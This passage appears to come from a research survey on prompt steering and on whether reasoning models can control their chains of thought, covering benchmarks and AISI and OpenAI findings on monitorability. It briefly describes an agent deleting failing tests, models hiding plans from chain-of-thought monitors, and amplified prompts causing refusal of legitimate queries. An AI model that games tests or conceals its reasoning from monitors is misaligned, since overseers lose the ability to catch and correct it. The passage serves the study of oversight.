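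A different explanation is that methods such as FUDGE and DExperts were designed for weaker, untuned models. Tuning does not seem to have interfered with these methods, since their ratings barely changed. For avoiding toxicity, FUDGE scored 7.38 on the untuned Mistral-7B and 7.35 on the tuned one, and NeuroLogic scored 7.42 and 7.48. The methods still worked, but they didn't benefit from the tuning that made the plain request effective. They may also have scored lower partly because Ashok and Póczos chose the settings using only five sample texts per option, all from the sentiment task.

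The age of the methods explains more of the gap on AxBench, where activation methods developed on tuned models raised the best score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.509 to 0.871. But the most successful of them worked by copying what a prompt does inside the model, which supports the instruction-tuning explanation.

### Adding to a prompt instead of replacing it

Prompt contrast amplifies the prompt's effect, so it benefits from instruction tuning too. Other methods can also work on top of a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte trained modules for individual formatting instructions from IFEval and used them with and without the written instruction. These results are for the version that edits a single layer.

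| Model | Prompt | Module | Both | Coherence, prompt → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 84.6 → 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 88.6 → 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 81.5 → 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 94.8 → 94.6 |

The module alone was less accurate than the prompt on three of the four models, but adding it to the prompt improved accuracy on all four. The gain was largest on Mistral-7B, where the prompt alone was least accurate, and smallest on Gemma-2-9B, where it was most accurate. Such a module may add less as models get better at following instructions.

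Prompting alone therefore doesn't outperform combined methods, but combined methods still have side effects. Coherence fell on every model in these tests, though hardly at all on Gemma-2-9B, and amplifying a system prompt made models refuse more legitimate queries. Rewriting the prompt is worth trying first. In Yang and colleagues' tests, replacing the simple prompt with the engineered one strengthened the concept in the generated text and cut the loss of relevance by almost two thirds.

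## Can a prompt steer the chain of thought itself?

A prompt that steers a reasoning model's answer well may have little effect on its chain of thought. In an example from *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 had to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words. It correctly answered 15, but its chain of thought began "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", which already breaks the limit.

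### The same rule in two places

Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, studied such failures with a test suite called CoT-Control. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, a post about the same work, describes more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one rule for the chain of thought. The five benchmarks cover science, general academic knowledge, very hard expert questions, the use of software tools and repairs to real programs. The rules fall into three groups:

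- Suppression rules require the model to leave something out, for example to reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome".
- Addition rules require something extra, such as a given word at the end of every sentence.
- Style rules change the form of the text, for example to lowercase letters only.

The score is the share of chains of thought that obey their rule. Yueh-Han and colleagues tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They first reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.7% on its chain of thought and 61.9% on its answers. The abstract of the conference version gives 5% for instructions like the one about chromosomes, which may cover a different set of rules from the 2.7% figure.

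The models often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it, so misunderstanding the request doesn't explain their failures.

Kwon and colleagues found a similar gap with a smaller test, ReasonIF, which has 300 questions and six kinds of rule. They gave six open-weight models two versions of each rule, one applying to the chain of thought and the other to reasoning the model had to write out in the visible answer. On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time in the chain of thought and 57.3% in the answer. The largest Qwen3 model did best in both, with 25.0% and 78.7%.

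No model wrote its chain of thought in JSON or all capitals when asked, although GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON rule in 75% of its answers. Language was much easier to control, and DeepSeek-R1 used the requested language every time. This fits Srivastav's finding that a prompt alone moved most of a small model's reasoning into Chinese.

Even 15.6% may overstate how often the models followed the rules. Of the 52 language requests, 14 were for English, so a model that always reasons in English would pass 27% of them by default. Kwon and colleagues also set the word limits so that about a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary chains of thought would meet them. So that model could score about 8% on the whole test while ignoring every rule.

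### Size, training and length

In two families of open-weight models, larger models controlled their chains of thought somewhat better than smaller ones, though the benefit shrank at the largest sizes. Models had less control when they were allowed to reason for longer. Reinforcement learning also reduced control in one experiment, where a version of Olmo-3-7B lost more than 90% of its control score while it trained on mathematics problems.

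Some of the effect of length may come from the scoring. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each sentence. It has a 61% chance of getting through 50 sentences without a slip but only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500, even though its control over each sentence is the same.

Difficulty seems to have an effect separate from that of length. In ReasonIF, models followed the rules less often on the problem sets they solved less often. The correlation averaged 0.78 and remained positive after Kwon and colleagues controlled for reasoning length. Each model's correlation is based on only five problem sets, so its exact size means little. Yueh-Han and colleagues likewise found less control on harder problems, and less when the model needed its chain of thought to reach the correct answer. A plausible reason is that a model that can solve a problem without written steps can write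 them in any form.

Reinforcement learning can also increase this control, as OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported in November 2026. The decline in Olmo is therefore a poor basis for predicting how later models will behave.

### Why OpenAI welcomes the failures

OpenAI calls low control "a feature, not a bug" because the chain of thought helps people oversee AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one AI model usually reviews another's actions and the text in which it plans them, so that the monitor can stop the other model before it causes harm. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the chain of thought do better than those that see only the actions.

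A programming agent that can't get its code to pass a set of tests might decide to delete the tests. If its chain of thought mentions the plan, a monitor can block the deletion. If the agent could make the same plan without writing it down, the monitor would have to recognise the problem from the action alone, which might look like routine tidying. A model that can't keep "chromosome" out of its reasoning when a user asks it to probably can't keep "delete the tests" out either. A monitor is therefore more likely to get useful information from a chain of thought that the model has little control over.

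A model's limited control over its chain of thought doesn't guarantee that monitoring it will work. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this kind of oversight misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. OpenAI says it could fail even if control stays low, because training that rewards or penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought may make the text less informative. The company says it avoids applying such pressure to its frontier models. It also announced that it would report control scores for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, as an early warning.

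Kwon and colleagues regard the same weakness as a defect. They argue that a user should be able to read the reasoning in their own language, keep it within a budget, or get it as JSON that a program can check. They also expect models that follow instructions while reasoning to be easier to audit and harder to manipulate.

These views concern different kinds of control, so they conflict less than they seem to. Translating or numbering the steps makes a chain of thought easier to inspect, while leaving out incriminating content makes it useless to a monitor. An average over all the rules does not distinguish between the two kinds.

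### Whether the rules measure concealment

An agent can hide a plan by writing an innocent reason for a harmful action, which CoT-Control doesn't test. OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would use models that already pursue harmful goals and see whether they can control their reasoning to evade a monitor. Such models are hard to obtain, so CoT-Control instead measures whether models obey a user's instructions, such as rules about capital letters or missing words. It may therefore over- or underestimate models' ability to evade a monitor.

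The argument for using simple rules is that following them should be easier than concealment. If a model can't avoid one word, it is unlikely to sustain a false account of its plans over hundreds of sentences. Yueh-Han and colleagues also found that control remained poor when they gave models an incentive to evade monitors instead of a direct request.

That argument assumes models fail because they can't control the content. But Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that part of the failure comes from how chains of thought begin. A low score may therefore understate how much control a model has over the rest of the text.

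Their comparison of twelve models also suggests that the rules measure at least two separate abilities. Models that followed one addition or style rule well tended to follow the others well, with an average correlation of 0.61. The two suppression rules also correlated with each other, at 0.74, but the average correlation between suppression rules and the rest was −0.29. Models with better control over additions and style were mostly easier to monitor, while better suppression was sometimes associated with being harder to monitor.

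These correlations are tentative because they come from twelve models and two suppression rules. If they hold up, a rise in the overall score could be a good or bad sign for oversight, depending on which rules caused it. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting suppression separately.

### Newer models

The frontier scores in CoT-Control cover models from early 2026 and before, and later evidence is less reassuring. In December 2026, AISI reported that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

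One of these properties is that models have difficulty controlling their visible reasoning. According to the Chinese site 凤凰网科技's news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their chains of thought. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

AISI's test is a suppression task, so the objection to style rules applies less to it than to most of CoT-Control. But its result covers only explicit requests, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave out such content in ordinary use without being asked.

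Progress may also differ between developers. In an October forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) wrote that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its chain of thought better than any other current model, and that Gemini models generally do this better than OpenAI's. This is one person's reading of the scores and needs confirmation. In its November study, OpenAI expects the general trend to continue. It calls control of the chain of thought an imperfect measure, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

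### Whether reasoning helps the answer comply

Most users care more about whether the answer follows their instructions. Reasoning might help with this, since the model can use it to plan how to meet each requirement. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind contrastive decoding) tested this by asking models to answer with and without first reasoning step by step. They used IFEval and ComplexBench, whose instructions combine several requirements that can depend on each other. The table shows the percentage of requirements that selected models met, first without reasoning and then with it.

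| Model | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 → 79.5 | 66.9 → 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 → 90.2 | 69.8 → 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 → 84.3 | 71.2 → 71.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 → 59.0 | 55.8 → 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 → 77.3 | 66.8 → 60.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 → 56.4 | 60.4 → 58.3 |

Reasoning lowered the IFEval score for 13 of 14 models and the ComplexBench score for all of them. Mixtral on IFEval was the exception.

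Models trained to reason lost fewer points on IFEval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% in its thinking mode, 0.4 points below its ordinary mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3. These comparisons are less controlled because the reasoning versions may also have had other training. They still suggest that the large losses in the table come from asking models to reason in a way they weren't trained to, and that such losses may not apply to current reasoning models.

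Li and colleagues read the responses to see what had changed. Reasoning helped with requirements that need planning or counting, such as valid JSON, six uses of the letter q or exactly 15 capitalised words. It hurt when the model planned the content but overlooked a simple rule, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters. It also led models to add unrequested text, such as an English explanation after a response that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

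A possible cause is that the model gives less weight to the instructions when it writes the answer. Li and colleagues found that models' attention to the words stating the requirements was lower after a chain of thought. Some reduction is inevitable, because a model's attention weights add up to one and a chain of thought spreads them over many more tokens. The measurement therefore doesn't prove that lower attention caused the mistakes.

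They also trained a classifier to decide, for each instruction, whether the model should reason at all. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple formatting rules, this raised Llama-3-8B's score from 59.0% to 69.7% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 57.7% to 68.8%. But 10 of the 13 models with published scores still did better when they were never asked to reason.

That option isn't open to someone who needs the reasoning to solve the problem. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this case with MathIF, a set of 420 math questions that each come with one, two or three rules for the response. For example, a model might have to solve a competition problem in Chinese, without commas, and end with a set phrase. Their strict score counts a response only if it follows every rule. The table gives results for five of the 23 models tested. The last two columns show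 how often the final answer was correct, whether or not the response followed the rules.

| Model | Followed every rule | Correct, no rules given | Correct, rules given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4% | 71.2% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1% | 59.8% | 36.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |

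Qwen3-14B scored highest, at 50.7%, but still broke at least one rule in about half its responses. The rules also made most models worse at mathematics. Some of that loss may come from the marking, which required an exact match with the reference answer and could reject a correct answer if a rule had changed its form.

In the table, Qwen3-32B followed the rules twice as often as R1-Distill-Llama-8B and lost far less accuracy in doing so, which shows that one model can be better than another at both reasoning and following instructions. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Fu and colleagues' conclusion that the two trade off. The trade-off is clearer between versions of the same model.

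Training the untuned model Qwen2.5-7B to reason, first by imitating another model's chains of thought and then by reinforcement learning, raised its average accuracy on mathematics from 13.6% to 32.8%. The share of its responses that followed every rule fell from 16.0% to 7.6%, or from 67 responses to 32. The same training barely changed the compliance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose fully compliant responses fell from 41 to 36. Neither model followed instructions well to begin with, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when developers train for reasoning and instruction following together.

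Longer reasoning also went with more broken rules. Hard problems could have caused both, so Fu and colleagues changed the length directly. When they used budget forcing to make a small model reason for longer on GSM8K problems, it followed fewer of the rules. They also continued training the model with different limits on response length. Raising the limit from about 1,000 tokens to about 8,000 lowered the share of responses that followed every rule from 19.0% to 14.3%, but raised the average mathematics score from 28.7% to 39.8%. Controllers that shorten reasoning might therefore improve compliance as well as save tokens, but their designers measured accuracy and length, not whether answers followed instructions.

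If the problem is the distance between the instruction and the answer, repeating the rules just before the answer should help. Fu and colleagues repeated them at the end of the chain of thought. The share of Qwen3-32B's responses that followed every rule rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A developer who only needs a particular layout might avoid this loss of accuracy by letting the model solve the problem first and reformat the answer afterwards, as Lee and colleagues did.
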